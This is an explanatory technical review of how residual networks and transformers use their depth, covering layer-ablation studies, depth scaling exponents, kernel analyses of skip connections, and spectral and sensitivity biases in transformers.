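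These uses should change the hidden states in different ways. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the running sum holds for a token (a word or piece of a word) after a given layer. With composition, the hidden states of easy inputs should stop changing early, and a deep model should begin like a shallow one and then add more steps. With a smooth path or averaging, a deeper model takes more but smaller steps. Neighbouring steps point in nearly the same direction on a smooth path, whereas with averaging, independent errors make them point in different directions.

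Averaging also predicts that the part of the loss due to limited depth falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. Suppose each layer adds (c + e_i)/ℓ, where c is the correct change and e_i is the layer's own error. The correct parts add up to c, while independent errors of typical size e add up to only about √ℓ · e/ℓ = e/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so these errors raise it by an amount proportional to e²/ℓ.

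On a smooth path, each layer approximates a curved stretch with a straight step, and the resulting error shrinks as 1/ℓ², where ℓ is the number of layers. If these errors are independent, they add up to ℓ^(−3/2) over all the layers, so the loss falls as 1/ℓ³. If they all point in the same direction, the loss falls as 1/ℓ². Before training has finished, imperfect fitting adds a larger error to each layer, and the loss may again fall only as 1/ℓ.

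| Use of depth | Updates in a deeper model | Neighbouring updates | Loss due to limited depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional assembly | Same early steps, then new ones | No general prediction | Depends on the data |
| Procedural assembly | Smaller, as 1/ℓ | Nearly parallel | 1/ℓ³ after full training |
| Ensemble averaging | Smaller, as 1/ℓ | Weakly correlated | 1/ℓ |

### How hidden states change

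Liu and colleagues ran about two million tokens of web text through Pythia-410m, an open model with 24 layers, and measured the angle by which each layer turned the hidden state. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90°, and the middle layers by much less. They then compared each token's 24 angles with two idealised patterns, an even one that turns by 26° in every middle layer and one that stops turning early. About 99.6% of tokens clustered near the even pattern. The other 0.4% were close to the early-stopping pattern, and the ones the researchers inspected were the first tokens of documents. A first token has no earlier text to draw on, so these cases are not evidence that easy tokens need fewer layers.

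In Pythia models of different sizes, the average angle in the middle layers fell roughly as 1/ℓ. Qwen2.5 and OPT, two other families of open models, behaved similarly, although the last few layers of OPT seemed to differ from the rest. This counts against a strict form of composition in which extra layers add new kinds of steps. But similar angles across layers only mean that each layer changes the state by a similar amount, and a layer that computes an intermediate result for the next one would also turn the state.

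The small steps may also be a side effect of normalisation. At the start of training with PreNorm, layer outputs are about the same size at every depth while the running sum keeps growing, so later layers change the sum's direction less. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, note that training could compensate with larger weights, but weight decay discourages this. *Void in Language Models* (2025) summarises a related argument, the "curse of depth", that this growth can push deep layers towards passing their input through unchanged.

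Neighbouring updates in Pythia were only weakly correlated, which is evidence against a smooth path. This weak correlation also limits how similar the layers can be. If two updates share a part of size c and have independent errors of size e, the cosine of the angle between them is c²/(c² + e²). A cosine of 0.1, for example, would mean the shared part makes up only a tenth of each update's squared length. Such layers would make changes of similar size but mostly different content. The same would be true if each layer added its own piece of information.

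### How loss falls with depth

To measure the effect of depth on loss, Liu and colleagues fitted the formula

L = c_m/m^(α_m) + c_ℓ/ℓ^(α_ℓ) + c_D/D^(α_D) + L_0

where m is the width, D the number of training tokens and L_0 the loss that no model can avoid. The data were 203 results from the Chinchilla study of 2022, which trained language models of many sizes. They had left out the 40 results with the highest loss, most of them from early in training. The depth exponent α_ℓ came out at 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 without counting the first and last layers. On average, the formula missed the measured loss by 0.4%.

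An exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3 is six standard errors below 3, so a fully trained smooth path looks unlikely. But the range within two standard errors is wide, from 0.6 to 1.8. The effects of depth and width are also hard to separate, because depth in the Chinchilla models grew roughly as m^0.67. The fitted depth term therefore falls as about m^(−0.8), close to the width term's m^(−0.98). The formula assumes a power law in depth, so a good fit doesn't rule out other forms, such as an exponential.

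Liu and colleagues also repeated the fit on 200 random resamples of the data. The mean exponent was 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.02. This spread is suspiciously small, because it should be close to the standard error of 0.3. The original estimate of 1.2 is also more than nine of these standard deviations from the mean. One possible reason is that the repeated fits stopped before the exponents had moved far from their starting values.

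If the exponents for width and depth are both 1, the best use of a fixed number of parameters N is to scale width and depth together. The loss due to limited size then falls as N^(−1/3). The Chinchilla study found a very close exponent, 0.34, but that value came from the same training runs, so it is not an independent check.

### Training students to copy a known teacher

Averaging and an unfinished smooth path can both give an exponent of 1, so Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks on targets whose structure they knew. These networks had 6 to 48 layers and no attention, and learned to match the output of a 128-layer teacher network. In one version, all the teacher's layers shared the same weights, which makes its hidden states follow a smooth path. In the other, each layer had its own random weights, which makes the path jagged.

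With the jagged teacher, the exponent was close to 1, and the students' hidden states resembled those of language models, with even steps and weakly correlated updates. With the smooth teacher, the exponent started near 1 and rose to 3 as training continued, except when the teacher put most of its probability on a few outputs. In that case, the students learned slowly, and the exponent was still near 1 when training stopped.

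The experiment shows that gradient descent can produce the pattern found in language models when no smooth path is available. But language models may resemble the slow case, because text often has only a few plausible next words and because the fitted formula implies that more training data would still have lowered the Chinchilla models' loss. If so, the main evidence against a smooth path is the weak correlation between updates. Neither teacher's task was made of a few distinct steps, so the experiment doesn't test whether composition would look different.

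Averaging is therefore probably a better explanation than a fully trained smooth path. The evidence is too weak to say that the layers are probably functionally similar, because neither the size of updates nor a loss exponent shows what a layer does. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude other mechanisms with the same signature. Experiments that change the layers of a trained model test similarity more directly.

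### Deleting, swapping and copying layers

Language models tolerate losing a layer much as the 2016 networks did. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting a layer seriously harmed next-token prediction only when it was the first layer. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, except after changes to the first layer or, in Pythia, a swap of the last two. Among the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting.

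Lad and colleagues suspect that the second half of a model works as an ensemble. As support, they report that groups of neurons predicted whether the next token would end in "-ing" better than any single neuron did. This is weak evidence because a classifier that reads 32 neurons has more information than one that reads a single neuron, whether or not the model combines them in an ensemble.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers and then briefly retrained the models to repair the damage. As more layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed nearly flat and then dropped sharply to the level of random guessing. The drop came after removing 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in Qwen models. In the 70-billion-parameter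 Llama-2, however, accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (common sense) fell with any amount of pruning.

Something other than averaging could also explain this tolerance. Gromov and colleagues expect deletion to be harmless when the deleted layers change the running sum only slightly, whatever those layers compute. The early drops in performance on GSM8K and HellaSwag also suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling facts.

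Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tried a wider range of changes on the 32-layer Llama2-7B without retraining it. Shuffling the middle layers did less harm than reversing their order, which did less harm than skipping them. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre one did the most harm. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers perform different functions.

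This result can still be consistent with averaging. In the example with (c + e_i)/ℓ, replacing k layers with copies of one adds the same error k times, totaling ke/ℓ, while skipping them loses kc/ℓ of the correct change. The weak correlation between updates suggests that each layer's own part is larger than the shared part, which would make copying worse than skipping. But then one layer could not replace another, and we would normally expect similar layers to be interchangeable.

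Sun and colleagues also ran the middle layers in parallel on the same input and averaged their outputs. Most test scores declined gradually, but GSM8K scores fell steeply. Feeding the average back through the same layers several times helped, and the best number of repetitions was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers. This could mean that layers depend on each other's results, or that averaging shrinks their combined change. If each output includes the running sum, averaging M layers adds only 1/M of that change, and repeating this M times restores it. The steep fall on GSM8K is better evidence that order matters, at least for arithmetic.

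### Whether harder problems use more layers

Csordás and colleagues examined how layers affect each other in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers contributed. Skipping one in the second half hardly changed later layers' contributions, but it affected the final prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Late layers therefore make important but largely independent additions. This fits the ensemble view better than any of the deletion results do, but only for the second half of the model.

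They then tested whether models rely more on later layers for harder problems. Their depth score is the average layer number, weighted by how much each layer affects later computation. The score stayed flat across the difficulty levels of the MATH dataset and across MQuAKE questions that require different numbers of reasoning steps. With 20 examples per level, the test could have missed a small shift.

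In another test, Csordás and colleagues predicted the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the smaller model's 28 would correspond to layer 24 of the larger model's 48. If the larger model had kept the smaller one's steps and then added new ones, the two models' 14th layers should have matched.

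Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared Qwen2.5 models on HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. They located the layer at which updates, on average, switch from opposing the running sum to reinforcing it, and called that layer's number, counted from 0, the effective depth.

| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
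|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 16 | 11 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Same, trained on reasoning text | 48 | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| Same, trained on reasoning text | 64 | 42 | 42 | 46 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models do not use more layers for harder problems. The larger models show a small rise in effective depth from HellaSwag to AIME24, but the two tests differ in more than difficulty. The measures are also unstable. By another of their criteria, one small model had an effective depth of 20 on HellaSwag, 1 on GSM8K and 24 on AIME24.

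*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) controlled difficulty more closely. Models read short family stories and had to name the relation between two people, which required combining 2 to 10 stated relations. The researchers decoded a provisional answer from the hidden state after each layer. In the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on easy stories than on hard ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Fine-tuning on the task made depth use more adaptive, especially when the fine-tuning did not have to preserve general language ability.

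These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Csordás and colleagues and Hu and colleagues average over the tokens of an answer, many of which probably need little reasoning, while Curth and colleagues study a single token that depends on the whole chain of relations. Training also matters, since Csordás and colleagues found that small transformers trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps of a calculation, though they examined only four examples. A residual network can therefore learn to compose steps, even if ordinary pretraining on text does little to favor this.

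### Steps that must come in order

Even Liu and colleagues find that some layers do not belong to one large ensemble. The first and last layers clearly behave differently from the rest. They also repeated an earlier experiment on how models recall facts, using Pythia-12b and the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". They corrupted the landmark's name so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", then restored one hidden state at a time. Two groups of layers proved important, an earlier one that retrieves information about the Space Needle and a later one that uses it to produce the city.

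Liu and colleagues therefore allow for a weaker form of composition, in which groups of layers perform different steps and averaging happens within each group. If ℓ layers form g equal groups, each group has ℓ/g layers and contributes a loss proportional to g/ℓ. If the groups' errors are small and independent, the total loss is proportional to g²/ℓ. For any fixed g, this total falls as 1/ℓ, so the number of groups cannot be inferred from the loss exponent.

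The number of steps matters because some tasks require computing results in sequence. To find someone's grandson through a chain of relatives, a model has to work out one relation before combining it with the next, unless it has learned a shortcut. Averaging many attempts at one step makes that step more accurate but doesn't perform the next one. Curth and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that a transformer's depth limits which of these problems it can solve in a single pass.

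### Reasoning text and looped layers

Within a single pass, information can move to higher layers and to later tokens, but never back to a lower layer. The longest chain of computation therefore has as many steps as the model has layers. Generating text removes this limit because each new token enters at the first layer. A 64-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 64,000 layers of computation in sequence.

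Each generated token carries little information to the next pass, at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. Later passes can also read earlier hidden states through attention, but only layers above the one that computed a result can access it this way. Csordás and colleagues note that turning results into discrete tokens may also remove noise. However, people rarely write out every step, so a model trained on their text may not learn to do so when necessary.

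In Hu and colleagues' comparison, training on reasoning text did not increase the effective depth of a forward pass. They infer that such training improves answers through longer text, not deeper computation per token. Even if each pass mostly averages over similar layers, a model that reasons in text can run many passes in series. An argument that averaging favours simple functions would therefore apply to a single pass, and would need a further step to cover the whole series.

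Looped models instead apply the same layers several times before producing a token. Looping ten layers eight times gives a chain of 80 layers without extra parameters, and hidden states pass between the loops without becoming tokens. The model has to learn to use repeated layers, since copying layers failed when Sun and colleagues tried it in a model trained without loops. Looping also leaves less room for averaging, because the repeated layers share weights and probably make many of the same errors.

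Csordás and colleagues compared ordinary transformers with MoEUT, a design that reuses layers, on arithmetic problems. MoEUT used more of its depth, and the amount it used varied more with the input. When the models were trained only to predict answers, MoEUT's accuracy on problems longer than those in training was 63%, against 48% for an ordinary transformer. When they were also trained to predict the questions, MoEUT scored 36% and the ordinary transformer 41%. The benefit of reusing layers therefore seems to depend on the training objective as well as the architecture.

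### Altered residual connections

DeepSeek-V4's parallel running sums are a constrained form of hyper-connections. Both they and Kimi K3's Attention Residuals change how strongly an early result reaches later layers, so a model might make better use of its chain of layers. Neither design lengthens the longest chain in a single pass, which still equals the number of layers.

LayerNorm scaling is a simpler change that targets the growth of the running sum. It divides the normalised input of layer l by √l to give late layers more influence. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it did not discernibly improve measures of depth use. Models that gained layers during training had higher depth scores than ordinary models in all but one comparison. The growth of the sum is therefore probably not the only reason late layers contribute little.

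*LayerRoPE* (2026) widens the running sum and tests the design at up to 512 layers. Its loss was lower than every alternative's at each depth, even after the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Ordinary PreNorm models improved up to 256 layers but were worse at 512. Under the 1/ℓ rule, doubling the layers from 256 to 512 would have halved the remaining loss due to depth, so the rule must fail somewhere in this range for these models. The better results with a wider sum show that additional layers can still be useful, but not whether they act as further steps or as further members of an ensemble.

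## How residual connections change the frequencies a network prefers

If a residual network works mainly through short paths, we might expect it to prefer smoother functions than a plain network of the same depth, because each path contains few nonlinear layers. Theory supports this for very wide networks, but only if each block contributes little. Most of the results therefore depend on a factor α that multiplies each block's output:

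y_i = y_(i-1) + α f_i(y_(i-1))

Dherin and Munn call this factor λ. The original residual networks have α = 1, although normalisation inside the blocks can have much the same effect as a smaller α.

### Input gradients in untrained networks

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) examined how the slope of an untrained network's output varies with its input. Their simplest networks had one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per layer, and they computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope resembled Brownian motion, a random walk in which neighbouring values are similar. With 24 layers and no skip connections, it resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. A 50-layer residual network with batch normalisation and α = 0.1 kept much more of the structure than the 24-layer network did.

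A noisy slope means a high-frequency function. Dividing the slope's spectrum by the frequency k gives the spectrum of the function. White noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so the function's amplitudes fall only as 1/k. The amplitudes of Brownian motion already fall as 1/k, so the function's fall as 1/k². From frequency 1 to frequency 100, the amplitude therefore drops by a factor of 10,000 in the shallow network but only 100 in the deep plain one. (The 1/k² decay of ReLU networks still applies in the end, but a deep network may reach it only at very high frequencies.)

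Balduzzi and colleagues explain the noise by counting active units. They assume that each input activates half the units in a layer, and that two different inputs share half of those active units. The parts of the gradient that pass through shared units agree, and the rest are unrelated. Each layer therefore halves the correlation between the two gradients, leaving 1/2^n after n layers. In a residual network with α = 1 and no normalisation, half of the gradient's variance at each block comes through the skip connection, which preserves the correlation. The other half comes through the layers, which halve the correlation, so each block reduces it overall to 3/4 of its previous value.

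We can also do this calculation path by path. In this model, gradients along different paths are uncorrelated, and the gradient along a path through k blocks has a correlation of 1/2^k between two inputs, the same as in a plain network with k layers. The correlation for the whole network is the average of 1/2^k over all paths, with each path weighted by its share of the gradient's variance. The table gives approximate values for 100 layers or blocks, along with mean path lengths calculated with the same weights.

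| Network | Mean path length | Correlation between gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 8 × 10^−31 |
| Residual, α = 1, no normalisation | 50 | 3 × 10^−13 |
| Residual, α = 1, batch normalisation | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| Residual, α = 0.1, batch normalisation | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Skip connections alone hardly help at this depth. Adding batch normalisation helps because it shrinks the share that later blocks contribute. Balduzzi and colleagues also analyse a design that weights each block by 1/√n and slightly weakens the skip connection to compensate. Its correlation stays near 0.6 at any depth, and its mean path length is one block. They note that each layer then does almost nothing, which is a drawback.

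The same contrast appeared in convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10 images. As depth increased, the gradients for different images lost their common structure much faster in networks without skip connections than in networks with them. But these results describe networks at initialisation. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the noise, and they leave open how the noise affects training.

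### Kernels of very deep networks

The neural tangent kernel is one way to connect noisy gradients to training, since it measures how much correcting the output at one input changes the output at another. In *Why Do Deep Residual Networks Generalize Better than Deep Feedforward Networks?*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2020) calculated this kernel for ReLU networks, taking the width to infinity first and then the depth. They scaled the kernel so that its value between any input and itself is 1. For a plain network, the value between any two different inputs then approaches 1/4 as depth grows, no matter how similar the inputs are.

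The figure of 1/4 is an average over layers. These networks have no normalisation, so the activations for two inputs become more alike in later layers, and the inputs share more than half of their active units. The gradient correlation therefore falls more slowly than 1/2^n. Between layer i and the output it is about (i/n)³, and the average of x³ from 0 to 1 is 1/4.

Suppose we train such a network on 100 examples. The kernel matrix has one constant mode, an equal error at every example, with eigenvalue 25.75, and 99 other modes with eigenvalue 0.75. Apart from the constant, the network learns every frequency at the same speed, so its spectral bias is gone. It can still fit the training data, but it memorises each example separately. Huang and colleagues show that if the labels average zero, the network outputs zero for every new input.

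For residual networks with α = 1/n, they found that the kernel converges to that of a network with one block. With random weights, each block adds variance proportional to α² to the running sum. The total over n blocks is proportional to nα² = 1/n, so in a very deep network every block receives almost exactly the original input. The tangent kernel is then an average of n copies of the same one-block kernel, and the network learns like an ensemble of shallow networks. For inputs of length 1 whose inner products are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the limiting kernel is −0.03, 0.16 and 0.47, while the deep plain kernel is 0.25 for all three.

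Huang and colleagues then used the kernels to tell zeros from eights in MNIST and aeroplanes from ships in CIFAR-10. With 200 training images, the plain kernel did no better than guessing at 1,000 layers or more, while depth hardly affected the residual kernels. But with α = 1/n, the residual kernel classified aeroplanes and ships best at a depth of only two. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain why real residual networks often improve with depth.

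### Eigenvalues of residual kernels

In *Spectral Analysis of the Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Residual Networks*, Belfer, Geifman and colleagues (2021) studied residual ReLU networks on data spread evenly over a sphere. They proved that the eigenvalues fall with frequency k as k^(−d), where d is the number of input coordinates. This holds for any fixed depth and any fixed α above zero, and plain networks have the same rate. At high enough frequencies, doubling the frequency therefore multiplies the learning time by the same factor with or without skip connections.

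The eigenvalues do differ in overall size. For two inputs a short distance r apart, each kernel is approximately 1 − cr, and at high frequencies the eigenvalues are proportional to c, apart from differences between odd and even frequencies. A kernel with a large c is a narrow spike, so a correction at one input hardly affects its neighbours. Belfer and colleagues found

c = n / 2π for a plain network

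c = (1 + α²n) / (2π(1 + α²)) for a residual network

They also tested the kernels as classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on small datasets from the UCI collection. The table gives c for 100 layers and the accuracy at 5 and 100 layers.

| Kernel | c | UCI, 5 layers | UCI, 100 layers | CIFAR-10, 5 layers | CIFAR-10, 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15.9 | 85.5% | 80.9% | 58.3% | 48.3% |
| Residual, α = 1 | 8.0 | 86.0% | 79.9% | – | – |
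| Residual, α = 1/√n | 0.32 | 85.5% | 84.9% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Residual, α = 1/n | 0.16 | 85.6% | 85.4% | 58.2% | 57.5% |

With α = 1, the residual kernel becomes spiky as depth grows and loses accuracy much as the plain one does. The UCI results for this kernel cover 63 datasets instead of 90 because the larger set caused numerical problems. The residual kernel keeps a stable shape if α shrinks at a rate from 1/√n to 1/n. The gap between the plain and stable kernels was largest on photographs of house numbers, where the plain kernel's accuracy fell from 74% to 21% and the two stable residual kernels stayed near 75% and 78%.

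If α shrinks faster than 1/√n, the deep residual kernel converges to that of a network with one hidden layer. This extends the result of Huang and colleagues beyond α = 1/n. Without biases, a network with one hidden layer cannot learn odd frequencies above 1, and the deep residual network gradually loses the ability to learn them as its depth grows. Either adding biases or setting α = 1/√n removes this problem.

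On UCI and CIFAR-10, the plain kernel with 5 layers was about as accurate as the best stable residual kernels. Residual connections kept depth from reducing accuracy but otherwise helped little. In practice, residual networks clearly outperform plain ones, so Belfer and colleagues conclude that the tangent kernel explains only part of residual networks' success. They suggest that the rest may come from easier optimisation, finite width or convolution.

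### Smoothness at moderate depth

Few people would train a plain network with 1,000 layers, so a comparison at ordinary depths is more relevant. In *Kernel-Based Smoothness Analysis of Residual Networks*, Tirer, Bruna and Giryes (2020) used kernels of networks with 5 and 15 nonlinear layers to draw curves through a few points on a circle. They measured smoothness by the typical size of the curve's second derivative, which weights each frequency k by k². With α = 0.1, the residual curves were clearly smoother than the plain ones, and extra depth hardly changed them. With α = 1, the residual curves were only slightly smoother, and extra depth made them somewhat rougher.

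Tirer and colleagues also derived upper limits on how steep the trained function can be. The limit is lower for the residual network than for the plain one if

α ≤ (3^(1−1/n) − 1) / 9

which is about 0.16 for 5 layers. These limits are too loose to predict the actual smoothness. At α = 1, the residual network's limit is over 1,000 times the plain network's, yet its curves were still slightly smoother.

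Belfer and colleagues point out that even the curves with small α have kinks. This fits their eigenvalue result, because a smaller α weakens the high frequencies without changing how quickly they fall off. Tirer and colleagues also note that the advantage may disappear with smooth activation functions instead of ReLU.

To go beyond the kernel regime, Tirer and colleagues trained networks with 5 nonlinear layers, 500 units per layer and standard initial weights. With α = 0.1, the residual networks again produced much smoother curves than the plain ones. With α = 1, the two were similar under stochastic gradient descent, but the residual curves were smoother under Adam. The advantage persisted when they added biases and replaced the circle with a line. This is evidence that the effect holds without the theory's assumptions, but the networks fit curves through at most 20 points.

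Bowman and Montúfar, in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022), study finite networks with α = 1, smooth activations and a fixed depth. They prove that, early in training, sufficiently wide networks learn the kernel's main modes first over the whole input space, not just on the training set. The width needs to grow only in proportion to the number of examples, rather than to its 24th power as in earlier proofs. The theorem applies to plain, convolutional and residual layers alike, so it gives no reason to expect a stronger bias in residual networks.

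### Convolutional networks and the sum over depths

For convolutional residual networks, *A Kernel Perspective of Skip Connections in Convolutional Networks* (2022) gives a recursion that adds one term per block. After rescaling, so that every image has the value 1 with itself, it has the form

K_n = (K_(n-1) + α² A_n) / (1 + α²)

We compute A_n from K_(n-1) by applying a fixed nonlinear function that describes the ReLU, then averaging over neighbouring positions in the image. Huang and colleagues derive a recursion of the same form, without the averaging, for how similarly an untrained network represents two inputs. This similarity is one of the quantities used to compute the tangent kernel.

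Writing out the recursion turns K_n into a weighted sum of terms from every depth, which resembles an ensemble of networks from shallow to deep. The result keeps α fixed as depth grows, which shifts the weight toward the deep terms. With α = 1, the last block's term has weight 1/2, the one before it 1/4, and the original input only 1/2^n. But with α = 0.1 and 50 blocks, the input would keep about 61% of the weight. The terms are not separate networks, because each A_n depends nonlinearly on the whole kernel before it, so the blocks interact as they do in the path expansion. The recursion alone does not determine which frequencies the network prefers.

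### From short paths to low frequency

Deep networks can also be smooth without short paths. Balduzzi and colleagues set the initial weights of a plain network so that pairs of ReLUs combined into a linear function, which made the initial slope constant. On CIFAR-10, these networks trained at depths of up to about 200 layers and performed about as well as residual networks, while ordinary plain networks got steadily worse with depth. Combette and colleagues analyse plain tanh and sine networks that also keep an informative kernel, even at infinite depth. The collapse to 1/4 therefore depends on the activation function and the initial weights as well as on the missing skip connections.

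The step from acting as an ensemble of shallow networks to preferring low frequencies has been proved for infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU networks in which α shrinks faster than 1/√n. Such a network learns like one with a single hidden layer and has the same spectral bias. If α = 1/√n, the kernel stays smooth as depth grows, but the network is no longer equivalent to a shallow one. If α stays fixed, the kernel becomes spiky as depth grows and the bias weakens.

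Residual networks with batch normalisation probably start near the 1/√n case, because De and Smith found that normalisation shrinks each block's relative contribution by a factor of about the square root of the depth. Training can then increase these contributions, and the trained ResNet-18 that Yan and colleagues tested depended on more than small corrections. The kernel results also don't cover attention, so applying them to language models would require a separate argument.

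Even where the proof applies, the advantage is only over a plain network of the same depth. A residual network with α = 1/n ends up with the same frequency preference as a shallow plain network.

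## Low frequency, low sensitivity and short description

A network that favours low frequencies favours simple functions in one sense of "simple". Researchers also call a function simple if it has a short description or, when its inputs are bits, if flipping one bit rarely changes its output. These properties often occur together, but some functions have one without the others, so we need to know which of them networks prefer.

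### Frequency and description length

The description length of a function is the length of the shortest program that specifies it, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The function sin(1000x) has a high frequency but a very short description. For the reverse, take a sum of 20 waves

c_1 sin(x) + c_2 sin(2x) + … + c_20 sin(20x)

and pick each coefficient at random to ten decimal places. This curve contains no frequency above 20, but any program that specifies it has to contain roughly 200 random digits. Given a choice between the two, a learner that prefers low frequencies would pick the sum, and one that prefers short descriptions would pick sin(1000x).

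*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) uses "simplicity" to cover low frequency, low polynomial order and compressibility. The paper evaluates untrained networks with random weights on a grid of inputs and finds that the three measures are closely correlated. But this correlation covers only the functions that random networks compute. These are very unlikely to include functions on which the measures disagree, such as sin(1000x), which has a high frequency but a short description. Compressibility is also only a rough stand-in for description length. The compression algorithm used in the paper looks for repeated patterns, so it would barely compress the digits of π, even though a short program can produce them.

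### Parities in place of sine waves

A bit has no values between 0 and 1, so a function of bits cannot oscillate as a curve does. Parities take the place of sine waves. If we write each bit as −1 or 1, the parity of a set P of bits is their product, χ_P(x). Every function of n bits is a weighted sum of such parities in exactly one way, as Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*:

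f(x) = Σ λ_P χ_P(x)

The number of bits in P, written |P|, corresponds to frequency. The parity of one bit changes only when we flip that bit, while the parity of all n bits changes when we flip any one of them.

The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of single-bit changes that change the output, and the average sensitivity is the mean over all 2^n inputs. It equals

Σ λ_P² |P|

For a function with outputs −1 and 1, the squared weights add up to 1, so the average sensitivity is the function's average frequency. The table gives the values for some functions of three bits.

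| Function of three bits | Average sensitivity | Inputs with sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 8 |
| AND (1 only if all bits are 1) | 0.75 | 4 |
| Copy one bit | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1.5 | 2 |
| Parity | 3 | 0 |

Flipping any bit of 111 changes the output of AND, so 111 has sensitivity 3. The three inputs with two ones each have sensitivity 1, and the other four have sensitivity 0, so the average sensitivity is 6/8. We can get the average sensitivity of majority from its parities. Majority equals ½(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 − x_1x_2x_3), so each squared weight is ¼, and the average frequency is ¼(1 + 1 + 1 + 3) = 1.5.

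Sensitivity and description length can also rank functions differently. The parity of a million bits has a very short description and the highest possible sensitivity. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, state that low sensitivity implies low Kolmogorov complexity, but this is true only relative to the longest possible descriptions. Suppose a function of 20 bits outputs 0 except on a random 1% of its inputs. Its average sensitivity is about 0.4, less than half that of copying a bit. Listing the exceptions takes about 85,000 bits, which is much less than the million bits of a full table of outputs but far more than "copy the first bit" takes.

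### What transformers prefer

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one element at a time and updates a memory at each step. They divided average sensitivity by the number of input bits, which gives the chance that flipping a random bit changes the output. For a Boolean function picked uniformly at random, this chance is about ½. When they drew the weights uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers had very low sensitivity, and the LSTMs' sensitivity was considerably higher. With the small initial weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, but the transformers' was still lower.

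They then trained both kinds of network on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels. These labels contain no pattern, so they don't favor a low-sensitivity function on strings outside the training set. Sensitivity rose gradually during training in both kinds, which resembles the order in which networks learn sine waves. Once they fitted every label, the transformers had again learned functions of lower sensitivity than the other kind of network.

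The evidence from real text is mixed. On two collections of film reviews, Bhattamishra and colleagues again saw sensitivity rise during training, but transformers did not consistently end up with lower sensitivity than LSTMs. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, measured how outputs respond to random changes in single tokens and found lower sensitivity in transformers than in other architectures, for both images and language. The difference may come from the choice of tasks or from how each group extended the definition of sensitivity beyond bits. A word, unlike a bit, can change in thousands of ways, and the result depends on which replacements the test uses. Vasudeva and colleagues also report that lower sensitivity goes with greater robustness and with flatter minima, where small changes to the parameters hardly change the loss.

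### Why long parities are hard

Hahn and Rofin explain the link between sensitivity and flat minima. Attention averages over positions, so without layer normalisation, flipping one of n input bits changes the output at any other position by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. But to compute parity, the output must switch from one answer to the other whenever any bit is flipped.

Layer normalisation can supply the missing amplification. It divides a list of numbers by their standard deviation, so if they are nearly equal, it magnifies the small differences between them. Hahn and Rofin prove that, for parity, this magnification has to grow with the length of the input unless the weights grow instead. But it also magnifies small errors in the parameters. If a transformer computes some function at every input length n, a tiny random change to its parameters will change its output on sufficiently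 long inputs. The average squared change is at least the function's average sensitivity divided by n, minus a correction that shrinks exponentially with the transformer's width. For parity the ratio is 1, which equals the average squared error from always answering 0 when the correct answers are −1 and 1. For copying the first bit it is 1/n, which approaches 0 as the inputs get longer.

A transformer that computes long parities is therefore at a very narrow minimum of the loss. To test this, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each function and length, and then perturbed their parameters. The damage grew steadily with length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew for majority, copying the first bit and averaging the bits.

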